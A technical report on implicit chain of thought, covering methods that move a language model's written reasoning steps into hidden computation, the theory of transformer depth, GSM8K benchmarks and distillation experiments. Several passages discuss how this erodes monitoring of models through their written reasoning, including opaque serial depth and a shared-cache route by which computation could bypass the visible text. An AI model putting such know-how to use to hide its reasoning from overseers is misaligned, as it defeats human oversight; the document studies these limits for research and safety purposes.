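# Internalizing written reasoning steps into hidden computation in language models

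## Answering with written steps, without them, and with hidden ones

Many large language models, which are neural networks that continue text, solve arithmetic, logic and planning problems more reliably when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought (CoT), before answering. Since 2023, researchers have developed training methods meant to keep this gain in accuracy without the written steps. The model trains on worked solutions, then learns to go straight from question to answer, with any intermediate work done in the numbers it computes internally. This is usually called implicit chain of thought, and training a model to do it is called internalization.

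### How a model produces an answer

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position in the text, mixing in information from earlier positions. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. A single run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The model then adds the new token to the text and runs another forward pass to get the next one.

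The number of layers in a model limits how many operations can follow one another within a single forward pass. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is popular in this research because it takes little compute to train, has 12 layers. GPT-2 Medium has 24, and the largest version of GPT-3 has 96. A model can get around this limit by writing down an intermediate result, which is then fed back in at the first layer so that the next pass can build on it. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) call this word-by-word process "horizontal" reasoning and contrast it with "vertical" reasoning, which proceeds layer by layer. They aimed to move the reasoning from horizontal to vertical.

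A model writes reasoning steps by the same process it uses to write any other text. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes chain of thought as plain next-word prediction, which a few suitable words in the prompt (the text a user supplies) can trigger.

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what each layer does. Developers first train the model on a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. Most methods for internalizing steps are forms of fine-tuning. Some of them use distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the outputs or hidden states of a teacher model. Typically, the teacher writes out its steps and the student answers without writing any.

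Two tools for inspecting hidden states appear later in this report. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property in hidden states, such as a carried digit in a multiplication. The logit lens converts a hidden state from an intermediate layer into token probabilities as if it came from the final layer, which roughly shows which token the state is closest to.

### Three ways of getting to 36

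Deng and colleagues illustrate the options with the question *x* = 12 × 3, whose answer *y* is 36. The intermediate steps *z* are 6 + 30, the sum of the partial products 2 × 3 and 10 × 3.

A **no-CoT** model is trained only on questions and answers. It learns P(*y* | *x*), the probability of an answer *y* given a question *x*. When given a question, it immediately writes the answer, such as 36.

An **explicit CoT** model trains on all three parts. It learns to predict the steps from the question, and then the answer from the question and the steps, which gives P(*z* | *x*) · P(*y* | *x*, *z*). When it answers, it writes 6 + 30 and then 36.

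An **implicit CoT** model has *z* in its training but leaves it out of its answers. If *ẑ* stands for the internal states that take over from the written steps, then

P(*y* | *x*) ≈ ∫ P(*ẑ* | *x*) · P(*y* | *x*, *ẑ*) d*ẑ*

The integral sums over all the internal states the model might pass through. An ordinary network computes just one set of states and answers from it, so the formula is better read as a description of the method's goal than as a procedure. The formula also doesn't guarantee that *ẑ* contains anything resembling a 6 and a 30, which only inspection can show.

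A no-CoT model and an implicit-CoT model look the same from the outside, since both take in 12 × 3 and return 36. They differ only in how they were trained. Researchers also use "no-CoT" for general-purpose models that they instruct to answer immediately, even though these models have almost certainly been trained on many worked solutions. In those cases the label describes how the model answers, and readers can infer little from it about the training data.

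Latent reasoning is the broader term for any reasoning carried out in internal vectors instead of readable words. It includes methods that give the model extra internal steps before the answer. In one of these methods, the model feeds a hidden state, called a continuous thought, back to itself as the next input, where a word would normally go. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes this change as the removal of one operation, the decoding of a vector into a token. That decoding is also what makes the intermediate state readable to a person.

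### What the written steps were doing

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) point out in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* that written steps serve two separate purposes. During training, they show the model a correct route from question to answer and provide feedback on every token along the way, whereas a bare answer would leave the model to find some route by itself. In use, they serve as a scratchpad, holding partial results for the model to build on. Internalization tries to keep the training benefit while replacing the scratchpad with hidden states.

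Written steps can teach a model during training and give it a scratchpad when it answers, and results can be misread if these two effects are not separated. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on school mathematics, got 20.6% of test problems right. When the model was fine-tuned to give only the final answer, accuracy fell to 5.2%. The second model had lost both the teaching and the scratchpad, so the comparison can't show which loss caused the drop. It had probably also lost the use of a calculator, which the models that wrote steps could call through special marks in their solutions. An implicit model loses only the scratchpad, so it is an informative third point of comparison.

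### The share of the gap recovered

To use that third point, take the distance between answering directly and answering with written steps, and ask how much of it the implicit model covers:

share of the gap recovered = (implicit − no-CoT) ÷ (explicit − no-CoT)

where each term is an accuracy. A value of 0 means that the hidden steps bought nothing over direct answering, and 1 means that they did everything the written ones did.

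Two implicit models can have the same accuracy even if internalization helped one much more than the other. In a hypothetical example, models A and B both get 50% on a test. A's starting model gets 20% without written steps and 80% with them, so A has recovered 30 of the 60 points between those scores, or half the gap. B's starting model gets 48% without written steps and 88% with them, so B has recovered only 2 of 40 points, or 5% of the gap.

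Real results can look much like this. Deng, Choi and Shieber trained several models by gradually removing the written steps. After this training, GPT-2 Small scored 30% on school mathematics, and Phi-3, a Microsoft model more than thirty times the size, scored 31%. GPT-2 Small had scored 13% without steps and 41% with them, so it recovered about 61% of the gap. Phi-3 had scored 28% without steps and 74% with them, so it recovered about 7%.

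The formula has the same form as the "performance gap recovered", which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023 to measure how much a strong model can learn from a weaker one's labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes that measure. When the gap is narrow, a point or two of noise changes the share a lot. The share is negative if the implicit model does worse than direct answering, and it can exceed 1.

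The share of the gap recovered also depends on which baselines are used. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained their own GPT-2 baselines for *CODI*, a paper that introduces a continuous-thought method, and got 19.1% without steps and 44.1% with them. With those baselines, the same implicit GPT-2 result (30.1%, to one decimal place) recovers only 44% of the gap. Shares from different papers are therefore only loosely comparable, and small differences between them mean very little.

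### School word problems, and a stripped-down version

Most of the accuracy figures in this field come from one test, GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released in 2021. It contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems written by people, each taking two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. A bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. One problem asks how many cookies each person eats if Beth bakes four batches of two dozen and shares them equally among 16 people. The worked solution calculates 8 dozen, then 96 cookies, then 6 per person, with a sentence for each step.

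The calculator marks in those sentences repeat each calculation between double angle brackets, as in <<4\*2=8>>. They later proved useful for another purpose, because deleting everything outside the brackets leaves a list of equations. Beth's solution becomes <<4\*2=8>> <<12\*8=96>> <<96/16=6>>.

GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training problems were too few for implicit CoT, so Deng and colleagues had GPT-4 write more. They prompted it 80,000 times, each time showing it five random GSM8K problems and asking for five new ones. This produced 400,000 problems, and they removed any with broken formatting or a last equation that didn't match the stated answer. The remaining 379,000 make up GSM8k-Aug, though later papers usually give its size as about 385,000. Models are still tested on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. GSM8k-Aug remains the default training set, and *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent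 Reasoning* (2026), for example, trains all of its models only on it.

The filter checks whether a solution agrees with its own answer, but not whether the solution is correct. The problems are also repetitive. Yerram, He and Choi (2026), in *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models*, reduced each problem to its pattern of operations and found that 100 patterns cover 53.3% of the set. The most common pattern, a single division, accounts for more than 24,000 problems.

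GSM8k-Aug comes with its steps written either as full sentences or as equations alone. Deng and colleagues used equations for their teacher model because they had found that more intermediate steps generally need more layers to absorb them. Shen and colleagues report an average of 20.3 tokens per problem for the equations and 49.0 for the sentences. The solutions an ordinary model writes itself are longer still. For a GSM8k-Aug problem about packs of chocolates, Yerram and colleagues show three equations beside a solution in which a small general-purpose model restates the facts and works through four numbered stages to reach the same answer. On the harder competition problems they also tested, such solutions averaged around 350 tokens.

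So a model that internalizes stripped steps has a short sequence to replace, and nearly every token in it bears directly on the answer. Success there may not carry over to reasoning as models normally write it. Deng, Choi and Shieber reported that GPT-2 scored 30.1% with their step-removal method and equations as the written steps. When Shen and colleagues ran the same method on full sentences, GPT-2 scored 3.2%, far below the 19.1% of direct answering and a share of the gap of about minus 100%. That result comes from a single run by a team with a rival method, so its exact size deserves some caution. Still, Yerram and colleagues similarly conclude from their own experiments that tests on simplified steps overstate how well continuous-thought methods work in practice. When a paper reports that hidden reasoning nearly matches written reasoning, it helps to check whether the written steps were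 simplified.

### Why remove the steps, and why keep them

The main reasons to remove written steps are time and money, since every token requires a forward pass. Shen and colleagues timed a model with about a billion parameters on GSM8K problems. It took 0.16 seconds per problem when answering directly, 0.73 seconds when writing equations and 1.62 seconds when writing sentences. In Deng and colleagues' tests on five-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Medium ran at 14% of its direct-answering speed when it wrote out its steps and 73% when the steps were hidden. Some researchers also hope that a model that doesn't have to put its work into words might find better ways to reason than people's written methods.

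But people can also read written steps. Deng and colleagues (2023) listed the loss of that transparency among the limitations of their method. By 2025 it had become a safety concern in its own right. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organizations, called the chance to monitor models through their written reasoning "new and fragile".

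## What theory says hidden computation can replace

A layer works on every position in the text at once, but it can't reuse its own output, so a forward pass can perform only a limited number of steps that each depend on an earlier result. In an ordinary transformer, the design behind most current language models, only a written token can carry a result from the last layer back to the first. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) takes up this point from Korbak and colleagues and tries to make it exact. If a problem needs a long enough chain of dependent steps, some of the chain has to appear in the text.

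### Following links through a table

Suppose a prompt lists twelve numbered boxes, each holding the number of an earlier box, and asks where six links from box 12 lead. The path is

12 → 10 → 9 → 7 → 4 → 3 → 2

and the other boxes are distractors. Suppose also that a layer can look up one box at a time.

A three-layer model that follows one link per layer reaches 10, then 9, then 7, and has to answer at that point, which gives the wrong answer. If it can write down 7, it can start the next pass from that number and reach 4, 3 and 2. With *L* layers, following *k* links this way takes *k*/*L* passes, rounded up, so even a one-layer model can follow all six links in six passes.

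A cleverer method needs no writing, because the model can compute shortcuts for all the boxes at the same time. In layer 1, it looks up the box that each box points to and stores where two links lead: 12 leads to 9, 9 to 4, and 4 to 2. In layer 2, it combines pairs of these jumps and stores where four links lead, so 9 now leads straight to 2. Meanwhile, the position that gives the answer jumps two links in layer 2, from 12 to 9, and four links in layer 3, from 9 to 2, so three layers are enough after all. Doubling the jumps this way lets *L* layers cover up to 2^*L* − 1 links instead of *L*, provided the hidden states have room for the shortcuts.

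Small trained models can do something similar. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, trained transformers on a similar task, in which each hop leads back to an earlier point in a string of 256 letters. Without writing any steps, a six-layer model answered 99.9% of 16-hop problems and 99.6% of 32-hop problems correctly, while a one-layer model got about 49%, where guessing gets at least 25%. A three-layer model got 97.2% at 16 hops, although the doubling scheme can handle only seven hops with three layers. It had either found a better method or exploited the fact that the strings used only four different letters. Counting layers alone can therefore badly underestimate what a model can compute in one pass, and a lot depends on whether the task has shortcuts.

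### Problems without shortcuts

Complexity theorists study this question with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when their size grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input. The gates in these circuits compute AND, OR, NOT and majority votes, and all except NOT can take any number of inputs.

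Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve any problem outside TC⁰ in a single pass if the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) recounts this result. Tracking five cups through an arbitrarily long series of shuffles probably lies outside TC⁰. It is among the hardest problems in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve when their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. It therefore lies outside TC⁰ if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, but nobody has proved that it is smaller.

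Written steps lift the limit only if there are enough of them. For an input of length *n*, a number of steps proportional to log *n* still leaves the model inside TC⁰, a result that Xu and Sato credit to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024). With a number of steps proportional to *n*, the model can solve problems as hard as the cups, according to the summary of Merrill and Sabharwal's work in *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025). Zhu, Hao and colleagues also credit Feng and colleagues (2023) with showing that written steps let a fixed-depth transformer solve certain P-complete problems, which are the hardest problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Most theorists doubt that P-complete problems have good shortcuts.

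Li and colleagues also proved the most general of these results, which is that a fixed-depth transformer that writes *T* steps can compute anything a circuit with *T* gates can. Each pass finds one gate's inputs among the tokens already written, computes the gate's output and writes it down. The theorem allows a different model for every input length, which is standard in circuit theory, but in ordinary practice one model has to handle all lengths.

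Internalizing steps doesn't add layers to a model, so an implicit-CoT model remains inside TC⁰. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a model can solve some problems at any length by writing out steps, but no training will teach it to solve them at any length in a single pass. These results concern inputs that grow without limit, so they have little bearing on GSM8K, whose solutions have fewer steps than even GPT-2 Small has layers, though one arithmetic step may well require several layers.

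### Loops and vectors in place of words

Developers can also give the hidden computation more depth by using a looped transformer, which runs some or all of its layers several times before it produces a token. Each round updates the hidden states at every position. Saunshi and colleagues point out that chain of thought is also a kind of loop, which adds one token per round. They prove that *T* rounds of a looped transformer can simulate *T* written steps.

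Xu and Sato show that loops can also be much quicker than written steps. To add eight numbers, a model that writes one addition per step needs seven steps, while a looped model can add four pairs in the first round, two pairs in the second and the last pair in the third. In general, the number of written steps grows with the *size* of a computation, its total number of operations, while the number of loops grows with its *depth*, the longest chain of operations that depend on one another. The same holds for continuous thoughts. (log *n*)^*k* hidden rounds give exactly the class TC^*k*, whose circuits have a depth proportional to (log *n*)^*k*, whereas the same number of written steps stays within the class one level below. The advantage is strict only if the levels differ, which is again unproved.

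To save rounds by running all those operations side by side, the model needs hidden states that grow with the problem. Each pass through a loop also recomputes the whole text, while a written step reuses stored results. Xu and Sato argue that a pass and a written step take about the same time on modern hardware, because reading stored results from memory is slow.

Xu and Sato also found that written reasoning does better on some counting problems that are too hard to solve exactly but can be approximated with random trials. For example, one can estimate how many settings of a bank of switches satisfy a rule by trying random settings and measuring the share that work. A model that writes its reasoning can run such trials in its own text because it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. Hidden reasoning, as Xu and Sato define it, involves no randomness between one output token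 and the next. If randomness really helps with some of these problems, as they assume, hidden reasoning can't match written reasoning on them. A latent method that added random noise to its vectors would fall outside their definition.

### One vector, several branches

Graph search is the clearest example of what a vector might do that a word can't. Zhu and colleagues consider a list of one-way links between nodes, a starting node and two candidate destinations, only one of which is reachable. Suppose the search starts at A, which leads to B and C. B leads to D, C leads to E, and the candidates are E and F. A model that writes out its search has to pick a branch. If it picks B, it reaches a dead end at D and must go back.

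A continuous thought can follow both branches, because each node has its own vector and the model can add vectors. In the construction by Zhu and colleagues, the first thought is the vector for A, the second combines the vectors for A, B and C, and the third combines those for all five nodes, A to E. The model then checks which candidate the combined vector, called a superposition, contains. Zhu and colleagues prove that a transformer with only two layers can solve the problem in *D* thoughts, where *D* is the graph's diameter, the largest number of links separating any two connected nodes. The best method known that uses written steps and a fixed number of layers takes on the order of *n*² steps for *n* nodes. For a graph with 100 nodes and a diameter of 10, that is 10 thoughts compared with roughly 10,000 written steps.

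The comparison may overstate the advantage of vectors, because nobody has shown that written search needs that many steps. The proof also assumes that the token vectors are at right angles to one another, so that the model can add them up and still tell them apart. This requires at least as many dimensions as tokens. GPT-2 Small has only 768 dimensions for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Vectors that are nearly at right angles might be enough, but they become harder to separate as the model adds more of them together. A later section discusses whether trained models search this way at all.

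### Exact calculation against open search

Turning a vector into a word throws information away, and sometimes that helps. If a small error creeps into a hidden state but the model still picks the token "96", the next pass starts from a clean 96. A continuous thought carries the error along. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, give a formula for how such errors build up over *M* steps:

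expected squared error = *dσ*² · (1 − *a*^(2*M*)) ÷ (1 − *a*²)

Here *d* is the number of entries in the vector, *σ*² is the variance of the fresh noise that each step adds to each entry, and *a* is the largest factor by which a step can multiply an existing error. Because *a* is a maximum, the formula is safest to read as an upper limit. If *a* is 1.1, the limit after six steps is about ten times its value after one step, and after 20 steps it is about 211 times. If *a* is 0.9, the limit never exceeds 5.3 times its one-step value, however many steps follow. The theory therefore predicts a breakdown on long calculations only for models that amplify their own errors.

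Zou and colleagues also prove that written steps are immune to noise too weak to change which token the model picks, but this is true almost by definition. Stronger noise produces a wrong token, and the following steps build on it.

The main theorem of Zou and colleagues describes a trade-off between resisting noise and exploring alternatives. They measure a model's certainty at each step by the probability of its most likely token. At a certainty of 0.99, that token's raw score is at least 4.6 higher than the runner-up's, so it takes a lot of noise to reverse their order. At 0.6, the guaranteed lead is only 0.4. But a model that puts 99% of its probability on one option explores badly, because it leaves almost none for the others. Zou and colleagues use this trade-off to explain why Coconut, the continuous-thought method that Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does better than written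 steps on a planning test called ProsQA but worse on GSM8K.

The idea was tested by adding random noise to a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. With written steps, accuracy held steady up to a threshold and then collapsed. With continuous thoughts, it fell from the start, and faster on GSM8K than on ProsQA. This fits the theory, but the two curves aren't directly comparable because the noise was added to the hidden states in one model and just before the output in the other. The trade-off also applies to a single step, so it doesn't rule out a model that searches in vectors and then calculates in words.

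### Measuring the depth that nobody can read

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a single number for comparing designs, *opaque serial depth*, which is the length of the longest serial computation a model can carry out without passing through an interpretable intermediate step. Counting layers instead is awkward because people disagree about what a layer is.

To calculate it, they treat the model's computation as a circuit in which each gate takes at most two numbers. They mark the points that people can read, such as the input, the output and any written tokens, and find the longest path between marked points that doesn't pass through another. The strict definition uses the shallowest circuit that does the same job with size polynomial in the number of parameters. Without the size limit, a gigantic lookup table would make every model look shallow. Finding the shallowest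 circuit is generally intractable, so they calculate an upper bound from the model's actual design.

Their simplest example is a network that takes one number, passes it through two hidden layers of four units each, and returns one number. Multiplication has depth 1. Adding four numbers has depth 2, because two pairs can be added in parallel before their sums are added together. Adding *n* numbers has depth log₂ *n*, rounded up. Each hidden unit ends by applying a simple function of depth 1.

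- The first hidden layer multiplies and applies the function: 1 + 1 = 2.
- The second multiplies, adds four numbers and applies the function: 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.
- The output multiplies and adds four numbers: 1 + 2 = 3.

The total is 9. Bounds worked out by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, range from 4,490 for the smallest model examined to 11,662 for the largest.

The definition leaves open what counts as interpretable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, supplies a rule based on where the tokens come from. A written token counts as interpretable if the model first learned to produce such tokens by imitating material that people understand, such as text or code. Developers must also not have added new kinds of output that have no human meaning, or turned the tokens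 into a code for something else, such as hidden states. Later training doesn't change a token's status, even if the text degenerates into gibberish. Researchers can therefore calculate the depth before training starts, but the result won't reflect any loss of interpretability that training causes.

For an ordinary transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ *L* · (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

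where *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the length of the hidden vectors, *S* is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. Take a toy model with 12 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and a text of 1,024 tokens. Both logarithms are 10, so the depth is 12 × (40 + 10 + 17) = 804. Sheffield and colleagues multiply this figure by the number of loops or of continuous thoughts, which gives:

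| Toy model | Calculation | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 804 | 804 |
| Writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning first | 804 | 804 |
| Has internalized its written steps | 804 | 804 |
| Runs all 12 layers four times per token | 4 × 804 | 3,216 |
| Feeds back 6 continuous thoughts | 6 × 804 | 4,824 |
| Feeds back 1,000 continuous thoughts | 1,000 × 804 | 804,000 |

Writing 1,000 tokens doesn't increase the opaque depth, because a reader can inspect every token. Internalizing steps doesn't increase it either, and Sheffield and colleagues list the step-removal method of Deng, Choi and Shieber as an example. An implicit-CoT model makes more use of the hidden depth it already had. Continuous thoughts do increase opaque depth. The last row follows an example on the Redwood Research blog, which imagines Coconut running for 1,000 steps. According to Sheffield and colleagues, no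 open-source model that reasons in words exceeds a depth of 17,000. At 1,000 steps, even this toy model would be about 47 times that deep.

The figure for the looped model assumes that information can't pass from a late loop back to an early one. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument* (MBaert, 2026) describes how a shared cache could break this assumption. Transformers cache vectors from earlier tokens, and a looped model might save memory by reusing the same cache slots for different loops. With ten loops and five slots, loop 6 overwrites what loop 1 stored. When the next token's loop 1 reads that slot, it gets a result from loop 6 that never passed through the visible text. Opaque depth can then grow with the length of the text, even if the visible tokens are meaningless filler.

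Opaque serial depth measures how much hidden reasoning a design allows, though a model may use very little of it. The measure has still become part of public debate, most visibly about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which has its own section below.

### Whether training finds the solutions

A limit such as TC⁰ holds however developers train a model, but a construction shows only that suitable parameters exist. Zhu and colleagues, for example, specify such parameters directly, and training from random numbers may never find anything similar. Xu and Sato ran into this difficulty. They proved that looped transformers and Coconut have the same power in parallel computation, but used only loops in their experiments because they found loops easier to train.

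Coconut uses a training curriculum in which developers replace the written steps with vectors a few at a time. Zou and colleagues offer a theorem that training without such a curriculum must fall short. But their proof assumes that a model trained without one learns from hidden states that are worse than ideal ones by a fixed margin, and most of the conclusion follows from that assumption. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) addresses training more directly by analysing how it could lead to the superposed search in the reachability problem.

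The results of Deng, Choi and Shieber also suggest that a model often has room for the computation even when it fails to perform it. Phi-3 is far larger than GPT-2 Small but recovered much less of the gap on GSM8K. A computation that fits into GPT-2 Small would almost certainly fit into Phi-3 as well, so the difficulty was probably in getting the larger model to learn it.

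## Training on explanations that are never written at test time

If a model has the capacity for a computation but doesn't perform it, different training might help. The simplest approaches change only the training examples, not the network's architecture. In one, the model learns to write explanations during training but gives only the answer when used. In another, a slow procedure, such as reasoning in text, produces answers, and the model learns to give the same answers directly. The main experiments date from 2018 to 2024 and used models that are weak by today's standards, so their accuracy figures are mostly of historical interest. Their control experiments are still useful because they help show what a model gains from someone else's reasoning.

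### Explanations as a second target

A rationale is a written explanation attached to a training example. Suppose a problem asks how much more carpet Jesse needs to cover an 11-by-15-foot room if she already has 16 square feet. The answer is (11 × 15) − 16, and the rationale explains that area is length times width. A model trained only on the answer has to infer the role of area, probably from many similar examples.

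Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, had PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, write rationales for training much smaller T5 models. Each question came with one of two prefixes, which told the small model to produce either the answer or the rationale. Training minimized

*L* = *L*_answer + *λ* · *L*_rationale

where each *L* measures how badly the model predicts that piece of text and *λ* sets how much the rationales count. Both tasks adjust the same parameters, so practice at explaining can change how the model answers. In use, the model receives only the answer prefix and writes no explanation.

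Training on rationales as well as answers raised the accuracy of a T5 with 220 million parameters from 43.6% to 49.6% on ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The gains on three other tests were between 1.1 and 2.9 points. The model also needed fewer examples to beat answer-only training on the full set. It needed 12.5% of them on e-SNLI, an easier test of the same kind as ANLI, 25% on ANLI, 75% on a test of common sense and 80% on arithmetic word problems. With 80% of the ANLI examples, a T5 with 770 million parameters beat PaLM, which was writing out its reasoning. Answer-only training at that size had difficulty matching PaLM even with all the examples.

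Hsieh and colleagues also trained the 220-million-parameter T5 to write the rationale before the answer, which makes it an explicit-CoT model. Its accuracy ranged from 0.8 points below answer-only training to 0.5 points above it, so writing out the steps gave almost no benefit on these tests. The model that trained on rationales but didn't write them at test time did better than the explicit-CoT model on all four tests, so the benefit came from training on the rationales. The small model may still not have learned to carry out the explained steps internally, since a rationale may simply point it to the parts of a question that matter.

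### Scrambling the explanation

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, tested this by placing the rationale after the answer. Because a language model writes from left to right, nothing after the answer can serve as a scratchpad for it, and in use the model can stop as soon as it has answered. For a question *x*, an answer *y* and a rationale *r*, the training loss is

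−log P(*y*, *r* | *x*) = −log P(*y* | *x*) − log P(*r* | *x*, *y*)

This has the same two parts as the loss above, with *λ* equal to 1, except that the model already has the answer when it predicts the rationale.

The rationales came from Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Three smaller students (GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B) trained on them and took three multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning. Averaging over the nine pairs of student and test gives:

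| Training target | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.9% |
| Rationale, then answer | 69.9% |
| Answer, then rationale | 73.2% |
| Shuffled rationale, then answer | 32.7% |
| Answer, then shuffled rationale | 72.0% |
| Answer, then only the key words of the rationale | 74.2% |

In all nine pairs, putting the rationale after the answer worked better than putting it before. One question is whether a nerd or a bodybuilder would pitch a baseball faster, and the rationale explains that bodybuilders tend to be stronger, so they can throw faster. Shuffling the words of the rationale destroys this argument, but the students still kept about 86% of the average gain when the shuffled words followed the answer.

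Shuffling the words of the rationales greatly reduced accuracy when the rationale came before the answer, but this is weak evidence that the students had been following the argument, because they had to produce a jumble before they could answer. On a test with two options per question, accuracy fell to between 21% and 45%, which is worse than guessing and suggests that the students often gave no valid answer. In a related experiment, Wadhwa and colleagues replaced many of the words with a mask symbol, and the students often filled their output with mask symbols until they hit the length limit.

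The choice of words did matter. Wadhwa and colleagues picked the key words by estimating how strongly each word of a rationale affected a model's answer. Picking words with Word2Vec instead, an older method that represents words as vectors, gave 64.8%, no better than having no rationale. They also trained GPT-2 with a row of meaningless tokens before the answer. This helped somewhat but never as much as rationales did, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain.

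The students probably learned which ideas connect a question to its answer, such as strength and throwing speed, rather than a sequence of inferences, but these questions hardly require one. Shuffling might reduce accuracy much more in long multiplication, where the order of the partial results matters. The teacher also had the correct answer when it wrote each rationale, and the baseball rationale opens by stating it, so even a shuffled rationale can repeat the answer.

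Wadhwa and colleagues also used the tuned lens, a refined version of the logit lens, to examine GPT-2's layers on questions that all versions of the model answered correctly. The model trained with rationales after the answer gave the right answer a probability above 0.6 from layer 32 onwards in 80% of cases. The model trained without rationales reached that level only at layer 44. Forming the answer earlier is at least as consistent with a more direct association as with a chain of hidden steps, because hidden steps would take up layers.

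### Distilling a scratchpad

The second approach keeps explanations out of the student's training altogether. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, start with two copies of the same model. The teacher copy receives detailed instructions and works in a scratchpad. A small program then deletes everything except the final answer, and the student copy learns to predict that answer from a much shorter prompt. If *y* is the teacher's full output and *f*(*y*) the extracted answer, training maximizes the average of

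log P_student(*f*(*y*) | *x*)

over many questions *x*. Because the teacher supplies the answers, the questions need no answer key.

Snell and colleagues tested this with T5-small on sums of numbers with up to eight digits. The teacher had learned from 500 worked examples and got 93% of the eight-digit sums right with its scratchpad. The student's accuracy without a scratchpad rose from 0% to 95%. A model trained on scratchpads and answers as separate tasks, which is essentially the two-part loss of Hsieh and colleagues, reached only 61%. Training on scratchpads first and answers second gave 72%. Snell and colleagues report using the same amount of training data for all of these methods.

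The student's 95% accuracy is impressive, but it had not practiced direct addition when it scored 0%. A fairer baseline would be a no-CoT model trained on correct answers to the same sums. The teacher is right 93% of the time, so a student might learn to add from the teacher's answers alone. A circuit of fixed depth can also compute all the carries in parallel, so the student may well have learned a method quite unlike the digit-by-digit one in the scratchpad.

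The result was much weaker with TK-Instruct, an 11-billion-parameter model that Snell and colleagues had trained to follow instructions. Its accuracy on direct eight-digit addition rose from 1% to 17%. Its accuracy on simple word problems, such as how many turkeys two people have between them, also rose from 17% to 30%, so it had learned something more general than the format of the practice sums.

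*Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) applies context distillation to context drawn from a model's earlier experience instead of to worked steps. It also distinguishes off-policy from on-policy distillation. In the off-policy version, which Snell and colleagues used, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. In the on-policy version, the student writes the text, and training moves its token probabilities closer to those of the teacher, which has the extra context.

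### Which slow procedures a model could absorb

Psychologists use "System 1" for quick, automatic thinking and "System 2" for slow, deliberate thinking. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, borrow these terms for a model that answers directly and one that writes intermediate text first. They used Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, as both teacher and student:

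1. Run a slow procedure several times on each question, without using any known answers.
2. Throw away the intermediate text.
3. Keep an answer only if it is consistent. For some tasks, this means that it won a majority vote among the runs. For others, it means that it stayed the same after a harmless change to the question, such as swapping the order of the options.
4. Fine-tune the model to give the surviving answers directly.

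They tested four procedures. In Rephrase and Respond, the model restates the question before answering. In System 2 Attention, it rewrites the question to remove misleading or irrelevant material. In Branch-Solve-Merge, which they used to judge which of two chatbot replies is better, the model lists criteria, scores the replies on each one separately and averages the scores. The fourth was ordinary chain of thought. The figures below are accuracies, except for judging, where they measure agreement with human judges.

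| Procedure and task | Direct answer | Slow procedure | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase and Respond: joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Rephrase and Respond: tracking coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| System 2 Attention: questions with a biased hint | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Branch-Solve-Merge: judging replies | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| Chain of thought: GSM8K | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

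In three of the five rows, the student did better than the procedure it learned from, which copying the teacher's steps can't explain. The filter is part of the reason, because it gives the student better answers to learn from than a single run of the procedure would. On the last-letter task, accuracy was 87.5% without the filter. Yu and colleagues also trained the model on its own direct answers after filtering them, and accuracy was 69.5%. So 39.5 of the 68 points gained on this task could be gained without the slow procedure. The whole training run used 200 examples and three parameter updates, so it probably drew out an ability the model already had.

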